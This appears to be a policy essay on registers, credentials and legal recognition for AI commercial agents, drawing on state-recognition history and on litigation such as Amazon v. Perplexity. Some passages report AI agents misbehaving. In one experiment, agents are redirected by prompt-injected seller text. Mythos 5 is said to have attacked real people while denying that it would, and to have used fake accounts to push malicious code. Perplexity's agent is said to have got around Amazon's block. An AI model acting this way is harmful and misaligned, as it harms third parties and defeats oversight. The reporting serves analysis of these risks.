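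Existing law can also apply to an agent's conduct without a register. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan points out that consumer protection liability in the United States already extends to what companies' autonomous agents do. A register would mainly help people find the responsible company before or after a deal.

### Admission to the United Nations

Long before AI agents existed, states had to decide whom to admit to their organisations, and on what terms. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly decides, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an applicant.

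Some of these criteria require the registrar to predict an agent's behaviour. A registrar can establish from documents whether a software firm controls a key, but the payment networks also want to assess whether the firm's agent will "operate as expected", which is more like judging whether a state will keep its promises. A registrar that makes such judgements needs more discretion, and applicants need more protection against misuse of it.

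In the early years of the United Nations, Soviet vetoes kept out several states with Western support, while states with Soviet support could not get enough votes. The Soviet Union offered to support Italy and Finland if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were admitted too. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members could bargain like this. In 1948 the court advised, by nine votes to six, that a member may not make its consent depend on conditions outside Article 4 of the UN Charter, including the admission of other states. But the deadlock continued until December 1955, when the United Nations admitted sixteen states in a package deal.

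A payment network would create a similar problem if it approved only agents that agreed to send all their payments through it, because exclusivity has nothing to do with whether an agent is safe. Published criteria make such a condition easier to challenge, but the 1948 opinion shows that good criteria achieve little if no one can overrule the body that applies them.

Switzerland was undoubtedly a state before it joined the United Nations in 2002. Similarly, a purchasing agent missing from a register lacks that register's approval, but it may still have a genuine mandate from a solvent workshop to place the order.

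### The European Community's conditions of 1991

When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, the European Community set conditions for recognizing the new states. Its guidelines of 16 December 1991 required them to respect the rule of law, democracy, human rights, minority rights and existing borders. They also had to accept commitments on disarmament and nuclear weapons and agree to settle certain disputes peacefully. These conditions on how a state behaved went well beyond the Montevideo criteria, which concern whether a state exists.

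The European Community had a commission under the French judge Robert Badinter examine the Yugoslav republics' applications for recognition. In January 1992 the commission found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions, but that Croatia had not yet fully guaranteed minority rights. Days later, the Community's members recognized Slovenia and Croatia. Germany had announced its decision to recognize them before the commission reported. Macedonia had to wait because Greece objected to its name.

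The shared certification that Ant, Mastercard and Visa plan could have the same weakness. If each network can still refuse an agent that passes the common assessment, the assessment is only advisory, as the Badinter Commission's opinions were. A network may have good reasons to refuse an agent, such as a high rate of disputed payments, but it should have to state them. Otherwise nobody else can tell whether it has a security concern or is trying to keep out a competitor.

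Conditions can still improve behaviour. Croatia's president promised to fill the gap the commission had found. But once Croatia had recognition, other governments had less to offer in return. A registrar can avoid this problem by making registrations expire every year unless the provider shows that it still meets the conditions. States cannot easily do the same, because no one expects recognition of a state to need renewal.

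### When a register decides who may trade

A register records facts when errors in it can be corrected with evidence and unlisted agents can still do business. For example, an entry might record that the software firm has controlled a public key since 3 March. If the date is wrong, the firm can prove the right one. The declaratory view fits such a register because the firm controlled the key before anyone recorded it.

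An agent must be registered to trade if others have to refuse unregistered agents, or if registration itself grants permission. Visa's approval works this way, since an agent cannot use Visa's agent payment credentials without it. The AI AGENT Act would work similarly for the new interfaces, because platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

A voluntary register can become mandatory in practice without any change to its rules. Suppose the software firm is missing from a voluntary list. If one supplier in ten insists on a listing, the firm's customers lose a few suppliers. If nine in ten insist, the firm can hardly sell a purchasing service at all, though whoever keeps the list may still call it voluntary. Safeguards should therefore depend on how much business an agent loses when it is left out, and not only on whether a government runs the register.

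A register that only records facts needs an easy way to correct errors. One that controls access to a large market should also have published criteria, written reasons, deadlines, and an appeal to someone who does not profit from the refusal. The AI AGENT Act comes close to this for refusals by platforms. The payment networks have not yet announced anything comparable for their joint framework.

Recording facts separately from permissions would also help creditors. If the FTC removed the software firm in June, a supplier with an unpaid invoice from May would still need to know who ran the agent. The register should mark the firm as removed and show the date, but keep its name, its keys and the history of who controlled them.

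### Who should see the principal's name

A public list of principals would make agents easier to trace, but it would also expose the principals' business. If anyone could look up which agent buys for the workshop, competitors could learn what the workshop is building from the parts the agent orders. The same lookup might reveal a person's medicines or political donations.

Europe has faced this problem with company owners. EU law required member states to open their registers of companies' real owners to the public, partly to help expose money laundering. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered seriously with owners' privacy and went further than necessary. Authorities kept their access, and journalists and others with a legitimate interest could still seek it.

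The same approach could work for agents. A supplier that receives €4,800 before it ships needs to know that the payment is final and that someone will answer for fraud, but it may not need the workshop's name. If it instead gives the workshop 30 days to pay, it needs the name because it is lending the workshop money. The public register could list the software firm, while the firm or a bank holds the workshop's name and discloses it under agreed conditions, such as an unpaid invoice or a court order.

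This makes the firm that holds the names a target for thieves, and it works only if the firm checked the names. The register should therefore record what kind of check the firm made and when. Otherwise, a supplier that obtains a court order could discover that the hidden principal is an empty shell company.

An ERC-8004 entry need not contain a person's name, but privacy is still limited because payments on a public blockchain are visible. A supplier that learns an address belongs to the workshop can see every payment made from it. A principal can use a separate address for each supplier, but this makes it harder to build a reputation.

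### Mutual recognition between registers

If every country and network keeps its own register, an honest provider has to prove the same facts many times. Mutual recognition would spare it some of this work. In the least demanding version, one register's operator accepts another's evidence, such as proof that the software firm exists, but decides for itself whether to approve the provider. This is roughly what the three payment companies announced. In a stronger version, approval by one operator counts as approval by all.

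The stronger version makes each register depend on the least careful one. Suppose three registers wrongly admit a fraudulent provider 2%, 2% and 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A fraudster who applies to all three gets into at least one with probability

1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 13.6%

With full mutual recognition, that one success opens all three markets. A careful register that would admit 2% of fraudsters on its own now has its market open to nearly seven times as many. Sharing refusals helps only a little, because a fraudster can apply to the weakest register first and still has a 10% chance. Raising the weakest register's standard helps more. If all three registers admitted only 2% of fraudsters and shared refusals, the chance would fall to 2%.

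The EU's rules on electronic identity offer a better model than automatic acceptance. They define levels of assurance for how reliably a scheme identifies people. A public service that requires one of the higher levels only has to accept another member state's notified scheme if it meets that level. The country that notified the scheme can also be liable for damage caused by certain failures. Agent registers could follow both rules. A supplier might accept a low level for questions about stock and require a high one for orders on credit. A register that carelessly vouched for a software firm would owe compensation to suppliers that relied on it.

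Registers should treat removals differently according to the reason. If someone steals an agent's key, every register should block the key within minutes, because a false alarm would interrupt the provider's business for a few hours, while a delay could do far more harm. Registers should take more care when a provider is accused of breaking its duties, because if they all copied the first register's decision, a single mistaken or politically motivated removal would end the provider's business everywhere. The other registers should receive the accusation and the evidence at once, then decide for themselves.

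## What goes wrong when too much is recognized

Wrongly admitting a provider to a register can harm more people than wrongly removing an honest one, because everyone who relies on the register may be affected. Governments make a similar mistake to wrongful admission when they recognize a state before its government has effective control of the territory. The European Community recognized Bosnia and Herzegovina on 6 April 1992, as war was breaking out. By the end of the year, Serb forces held well over half the country. Recognition strengthened the Bosnian government's claim to its borders but did not give it the means to defend them.

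A legislature or registrar grants an agent status prematurely if no one can yet control the agent or pay for its failures. If a law made the purchasing agent a party to its own contracts too soon, the supplier could claim only against an empty account, and the workshop could reply that the agent owed the debt.

Some registers already list agents that don't work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration under the ERC-8004 standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Of about 173,000 registered agents, only some 12,000 had a valid description file and at least one address where others could reach them. Many of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, owners had created almost half of all entries in batches of up to 182.

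### Manchukuo and the Stimson doctrine

In September 1931 Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 7 January 1932 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, notified Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any situation, treaty or agreement created in breach of the 1928 pact in which both countries had renounced war. Two months later, a state called Manchukuo appeared in the occupied territory, with China's last emperor as its nominal head. It had a population, a territory and a government, but Japanese officers made the important decisions. On 11 March the League of Nations told its members not to recognize situations created by such breaches, and the Montevideo Convention included a similar duty the following year.

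Japan maintained that the Manchurians had seceded on their own initiative and that it had therefore broken no treaty. Recognizing Manchuria as an independent state would have supported this defence by treating the Japanese army's work as that state's own act, whereas refusing recognition kept the responsibility with Japan.

The Stimson doctrine did not make Japan withdraw its troops, and Manchukuo lasted until Japan's defeat in 1945. The policy was better at preserving claims. The United States also refused to recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and it still treated the annexation as unlawful when the three countries regained independence in 1991.

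Refusing to treat a workshop's purchasing agent as a legal party won't stop the agent from ordering 480 parts, but it does prevent the workshop from presenting the agent as an independent buyer.

### Harm from agents that everyone can identify

More modest forms of recognition can also mislead, because people can easily take a valid credential as a sign that the agent will behave well. Two experiments show how much can go wrong in a market even when everyone knows who the participants are.

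*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for restaurant meals and building work. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their own descriptions by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at competitors, or inserting text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business.

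Signed credentials would help against an invented award, but not against fake instructions from a business whose identity is genuine. They also would not correct the most common fault in the experiment, which was agents taking the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A supplier therefore gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. The experiment used 2025 models and invented customers. Newer models may compare offers more patiently, but a credential check would not show whether they do.

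In the other experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told an agent what to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated alone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, an agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned.

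The company also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

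People didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse prices with Haiku. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading inexpensive things, so the size of the price gap may not carry over to machine parts. But they already knew one another, and no identity check would have shown them that their prices were worse.

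### Separating reliability from identity

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes documenting an agent's reliability in a profile separate from its credential. The credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, while the profile makes a claim about reliability that a test could disprove. Each profile covers a single deployment. Hsu is a former head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, and several co-authors work at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

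The claim has four parts. The framework is for banks and similar firms, but a profile of the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What it covers | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over if it can't continue | Places orders without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits |
| Operating domain | The setting in which the claim holds | Buying machine components for a small manufacturer |
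| Action classes | What the agent may and may not do | May request quotes and place orders; may not release payments or create other agents |
| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | A limit of €5,000 an order, enforced outside the model, and a log of every action |

An assessor can test each entry in the profile. For example, they could give the agent a stock file with an extra zero and see whether the software blocks the order for 480 parts. If the entry were that the owner approves every order, the assessor would check the approval log. An owner who accepts everything within seconds and never changes an order isn't supervising the agent, and the degree of autonomy listed in the profile would have to be higher.

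Profiles also differ in who has done the testing. At Level 1 the operator describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest of the four parts:

overall level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an outsider has tested everything except the safeguards, which the operator has only described, the result is min(3, 3, 3, 1) = 1. This rule is sensible because an outsider can test the agent's ordinary work thoroughly and still learn little about what happens when its spending limit fails.

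Every profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new model or wider permissions. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a bank uses an agent to resolve problem payments. The agent's credential refers to its profile, so a payment platform can see which deployment is calling and what it is allowed to do. When the vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has repeated the tests. This would help the supplier when the model behind an unchanged key is replaced, provided the operator reports the change.

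The profiles are still a working draft, and nobody has shown that a good one predicts fewer incidents. Operators assess themselves at the two lower levels. A profile also describes how an agent stays within limits, so an agent that always accepts the first offer under €5,000 could pass every test and still buy badly.

Assessors will also need to observe what an agent does instead of asking it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people outside the exercise. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so an assessor who relied on a questionnaire would have misjudged how it behaves.

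### Owners behind an underfunded company

A good profile doesn't compensate people harmed by the failures that remain, and an owner who expects failures can arrange to have little money at risk. In the 1960s, a New York taxi owner named Carlton held his cabs through ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. When one of the cabs seriously injured a pedestrian, the victim tried to collect from Carlton personally. New York's highest court held in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that underfunding the companies did not by itself make him personally liable, and that the legislature should act if the required insurance was too low.

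If agents could act through their own companies, an operator could do the same with less effort. Suppose the operator has €100,000 and its agent orders 480 parts for €48,000. If all the money is in the company that placed the order, the supplier can collect in full. If the operator has spread the money evenly over ten companies, the supplier can collect only €10,000, leaving €38,000 unpaid while the other nine companies keep €90,000. Operators could use the algorithmic corporation this way unless its rules prevented it.

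One reply is to require a minimum amount of capital. A fixed sum is easy for a registrar to check, but €10,000 would cover two unpaid orders at the agent's limit and be far too little for twenty. The requirement should therefore grow with the debts the agent can run up:

required funds = limit per order × number of unpaid orders allowed

With a limit of €5,000 and twenty unpaid orders, the company would need €100,000. That is a lot for a small business, though paying sooner or allowing fewer open orders would reduce it. The rule also works only if someone counts the orders, and a shared record of spending could be used for this too.

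Insurance spreads the cost of losses. Since a 1969 treaty, the owners of tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil have had to insure against pollution damage, and victims can claim directly from the insurer without first finding the owner. An insurer that expects to pay also has a reason to ask for a reliability profile before it covers an AI agent. However, insurers have little claims history for setting premiums, and they may exclude the large, unusual losses that victims most need them to cover.

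Owner liability is the best remedy when an owner deliberately leaves a company without assets. But making every owner liable for everything the company owes would discourage people from investing in companies they don't run. Owner liability also works only if a court can find the owner and the owner's money. A reasonable compromise would make owners personally liable if they let the company's funds fall below the required amount or withdrew money while claims were pending.

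The right mix of protections depends on who might suffer the loss. A supplier can refuse credit or ask for a guarantee, but a stranger whom an agent injures can do neither, so compulsory insurance is most important for injuries to strangers.

### One actor with many names

Setting up ten companies takes some paperwork, but software can open ten accounts in minutes. Security researchers call it a "Sybil attack" when one actor poses as many to outvote or mislead others.

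In July 2026 an agent did something similar without anyone telling it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

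AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The conditions were unusual, since the agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The incident is good evidence that an agent can invent supporters to get its way, but it doesn't show how often one would do so in ordinary trade.

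The opposite confusion arose when one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anyone who treated each account as a single actor would have overcounted in some cases and undercounted in others.

In agent registries, fake identities are already common. ERC-8004 bars only the accounts that own or operate an agent from reviewing it. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers who appeared to be acting together:

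| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the flagged reviewers may be honest, but the costs alone are reason enough to distrust the scores. *AgentValve* (2026), which draws on the same measurements, reports that over 98% of reviews include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A buyer's agent might trust any seller with a score above 90, and a single top rating can lift the typical rated agent past that threshold. The registry also doesn't limit how much the buyer then spends.

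Requiring proof of payment would help, but a fraudster can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee. A better remedy is to count only payments that cost the fraudster real money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates an unfamiliar seller by following payments outward from sellers the buyer already uses.

Suppose the workshop has paid €300 to a toolmaker it trusts. Another customer has paid the toolmaker €200 and has also paid €500 to a seller the workshop doesn't know. The link from the workshop to the new seller is only as strong as the smallest payment along it:

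min(€300, €200, €500) = €200

A fraudster who owns the new seller can easily create the €500 payment, because they are paying themselves. To create the €200 payment, they have to spend €200 at an honest toolmaker and can't get it back. In the strictest version of the method, a seller's combined score can never exceed what the workshop itself has paid to sellers it already uses, however many customers the fraudster invents.

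Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings on 66 million payments that agents made over 157 days in 2026. The best-performing version ranked a buyer's next new seller first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. To manipulate it, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar customers bought.

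The protection is proportional to past spending, which is a serious weakness for the parts order. The median payment in the data was one cent, and the average buyer spent about $37 in total. A fifth of that is less than $8, which a fraudster would pay for a chance at a €4,800 order. The tested buyers may have spent more than average, but a buyer should still limit its first order to an amount that past payments can support. The method also can't rate anyone for a workshop with no payment history, and it assumes the workshop's existing sellers are honest.

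Links to legal owners would also help. If a marketplace counted reviews by owner instead of by account, one software firm's thousand accounts would have one vote in total. An owner with ten companies, like Carlton, might still have ten votes.

### Flags of convenience

Owners can also choose who checks them. In 1922 an American shipping line moved two passenger liners to Panama's register so it could serve alcohol on board during Prohibition. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. Countries earn fees from the ships they register, and a private company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. Critics call such registrations flags of convenience, because a registrar that depends on fees has a reason not to be strict with owners who can leave.

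Several of the problems above occurred together in the case of the tanker *Erika*, which broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship flew the Maltese flag and belonged to a Maltese company owned by Liberian companies. It had valid certificates from RINA, an Italian body that inspects ships for a fee. In 2012 France's highest court held RINA liable for the damage, along with the man who controlled the ship and Total, the oil company that had chartered it.

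Ships registered abroad can still be well supervised. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have good inspection records in European ports, and the worst records usually belong to much smaller registers. The quality of supervision depends on whether a registrar checks its ships, and ports have found a way to measure this.

If agent registers all accept one another's approvals, owners could also register wherever the rules are loosest, but there is little evidence of this so far. ERC-8004 registrations grew faster on two blockchains than on a third with higher fees, but all three use the same registry software, so owners were not escaping stricter rules.

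Shipping's most useful remedy is inspection by the places where ships do business. Since 1982 a group of mainly European port authorities has inspected foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship whatever its papers say. The group also ranks flags by how often their ships end up in detention, and ships from badly ranked flags face more inspections. Under its long-standing formula, a flag with *n* inspections over three years goes on the black list if

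detentions > 0.07*n* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*)

The first term allows for a detention rate of 7%, and the others add a margin for bad luck. A flag with 100 inspections goes on the list at 12 detentions (12%). With 1,000 inspections, 84 detentions (8.4%) are enough, because bad luck is a less plausible explanation. The group does not rank flags with fewer than 30 inspections.

Large marketplaces and payment networks could do for agents what the ports do for ships. They could pool figures on disputed orders, rank registers by the same method with a suitable rate in place of 7%, and check agents from the worst registers more often. A registrar could try to escape a bad ranking by starting again under a new name, so agents from a new register should face frequent checks until that register has a track record. If the purchasing agent came from such a register, the supplier could still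 take the €4,800 order, but it should call the workshop before shipping.

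## What goes wrong when too little is recognized, and how to set the level

A supplier could avoid fake reviewers, underfunded companies and careless registrars by refusing every order from an AI agent. Governments have similarly refused to recognize regimes they disliked, but those regimes went on collecting taxes, seizing property and selling it abroad. Foreign courts then had to decide who owned the property.

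### One load of plywood, two decisions

In January 1919 Soviet officials took over a plywood mill belonging to A. M. Luther, a company formed under the Russian Empire. In August 1920 a London firm, James Sagor & Co., bought some of the mill's boards from Leonid Krassin, who headed the Soviet trade delegation in London. When the boards reached England, Luther sued to get them back.

In December 1920, the judge who first heard *Luther v. Sagor* ruled that the boards still belonged to Luther, even though Sagor had bought them. The Foreign Office had confirmed that Britain had never officially recognized the Soviet government, so the judge held that an English court could not treat the seizure of the boards as a government's act.

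In March 1921 Britain signed a trade agreement with the Soviet government, and in April the Foreign Office stated that Britain recognized it as the de facto government of Russia. In May the Court of Appeal reversed the December decision because of this recognition, although nothing about the boards or the decree had changed. It held that the recognition applied from the Soviet seizure of power in 1917, so the seizure of the mill counted as a government's act and Sagor could keep the boards.

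The first decision left the loss with the buyer, and recognition then moved it to the former owner, though neither had done anything wrong. The Court of Appeal's treatment of dates is still useful for agents. If the supplier confirms on Friday that the workshop signed a mandate on Monday, the order the workshop's agent placed on Wednesday was authorised all along, even if the supplier had doubts at the time.

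### The Namibia exception

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. The United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence was illegal and that member states must not deal with it in ways that implied otherwise.

The court held that South Africa's official acts in the territory were invalid, but that other states should still accept acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, whose effects "can be ignored only to the detriment of the inhabitants". A couple who had married in Windhoek, for example, should still be treated as married abroad, despite the dispute between governments.

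Suppose a shopper's agent buys a €40 kettle from a shop that bans agents, and the shop learns a week later that an agent placed the order. It can refuse the agent's next order. If it also treated the first sale as void, the shopper would lose her guarantee and any safety recall notice, although she paid the normal price. By the court's reasoning, the shop should still provide both, because ignoring the sale would mainly hurt her.

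The comparison is imperfect because Namibians had no say in who governed them, whereas the shopper chose the agent and may have accepted terms that forbid using one. The shop can fairly warn her, or close her account if she persists, but neither her choice nor the terms justify refusing to repair a faulty kettle.

The exception also doesn't oblige anyone to trust every certificate. British officials used to accept plant health certificates for fruit and potatoes from authorities in northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognizes as a state. In 1994, in the *Anastasiou* case, the European Court of Justice ruled this out, partly because an importing country must be able to question the office that issued a certificate. Similarly, a shop can reject a credential whose issuer it cannot contact. It should then offer the user another way to order, such as confirming the purchase herself.

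### What refusal costs

The most immediate problem is that agents stop identifying themselves. If a shop uses an agent's signature only to block it, an operator that wants its customers' orders to go through will leave the signature out. This takes little effort, since most agents already order through the web pages that human shoppers use. The shop then receives the same orders with less information about who sent them.

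Fraud filters have a similar effect on agents that aren't hiding anything. Lev Brodsky, the payments executive whom Daly interviewed, calls it a paradox that tools built to protect payments from automated attacks may hold back legitimate agents. He expects agents' payments to need a human's prior approval until payment systems can check agents' credentials. He has a commercial interest in payments and didn't estimate how many legitimate orders filters decline, but the mechanism is plausible.

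Refusal can also leave an injured party without a remedy in court. New York's highest court decided two such cases in 1923, when the United States did not recognize the Soviet government. In one, the Soviet government said that a purchasing agent, Jacques Cibrario, had cheated it of money meant for film equipment. The court would not hear the claim, because an unrecognized government could not sue. In the other, an owner sued that government over furs it had seized. The claim failed because a government in actual control of its territory was immune from suit.

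Anonymous agents could produce the same result in ordinary trade. If a card payment is fraudulent, the shop may have only a delivery address. A workshop whose agent got a good quote may struggle to enforce it against a supplier that says it never deals with agents. A law that made all agents' orders void would be worse, because a supplier that had already shipped could no longer sue the workshop for the price.

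If a small shop refuses to deal with a user's agent, the user can usually shop elsewhere, but a refusal by Amazon can determine which shopping agents are worth using.

### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser like any other except for an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to Retail Insight Network's summary of Amazon's complaint, the trouble began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon detected Comet's agent in its store in August 2025.

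PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes what followed, according to the complaint. Amazon told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Perplexity could not deploy Comet's agent there. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon raised the matter twice in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

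Amazon's lawyer then wrote to Srinivas on 31 October, accusing Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and demanding that it stop intruding "covertly" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November and argued in a statement that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

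Perplexity called the threat bullying. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, the company said that its agent only buys what users ask for, and that Amazon wanted to keep shoppers looking at search results full of advertising.

Much of the dispute was about the "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser normally sends to websites to name the software making the request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon had good reason to want to know which sessions were agents. But it had already told Perplexity to stay out, so Perplexity had little to gain from an honest label that would have ended the Assistant's access.

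Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted a temporary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, explain that Perplexity appealed and that court-ordered stays kept the injunction from taking effect.

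### Who enters Amazon's computers?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. California has a similar law.

The outcome of the appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's site. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. According to a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

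Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reports, one judge suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. Another said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI.

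The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading could also cover journalists and researchers who study online platforms with automated tools, often through accounts that users lend them. News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, threw out the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court wrote that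 an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The judges found that case different because in Amazon's case the users gained access through their own computers.

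The decision covers only access under the anti-hacking laws, on the facts then before the court, which is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" suggests. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including in tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how the hacking law applies to such agents.

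In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might sue them instead if they are the ones accessing it. He also expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

If courts draw the line there, they could encourage providers to build agents that a shop can hardly tell from its customers. An agent that runs on its provider's servers is easier for a shop to recognize, because the provider can sign its requests and the traffic doesn't come from the customer's computer. But the provider of such an agent also looks more like the party gaining access.

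### Back to the first court, and the block on Muse

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

The case then returned to San Francisco, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The appeals court limited its decision to the evidence it had, so the outcome could change if Amazon proves this accusation. For now, Perplexity is under no injunction, and no court has ruled on the contract claims.

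The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had breached the conditions they had agreed to as customers. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse stores these details securely and cannot see passwords. America's largest online shop is therefore blocking the assistant that placed most of Forter's agent orders in late November.

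The comparison with food delivery is partly fair, because a customer's permission doesn't oblige a shop to serve whoever the customer sends. But unlike most restaurants that refuse delivery apps, Amazon runs a competing service. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes "Buy for Me", an experimental Amazon agent that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep competitors out, as well as legitimate security concerns. A complete ban serves both purposes, while requiring agents to identify themselves and store passwords safely would address only security. Under the AI AGENT Act, Amazon would have to admit agents that met such requirements.

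### Limits on the action itself

A shop that wants to ban agents may not be able to detect them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents run in the cloud and can sign their requests, while others work in the customer's browser or phone. In the second case, the shop may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes flag a likely agent, but it can't reliably show whether the customer asked for the purchase.

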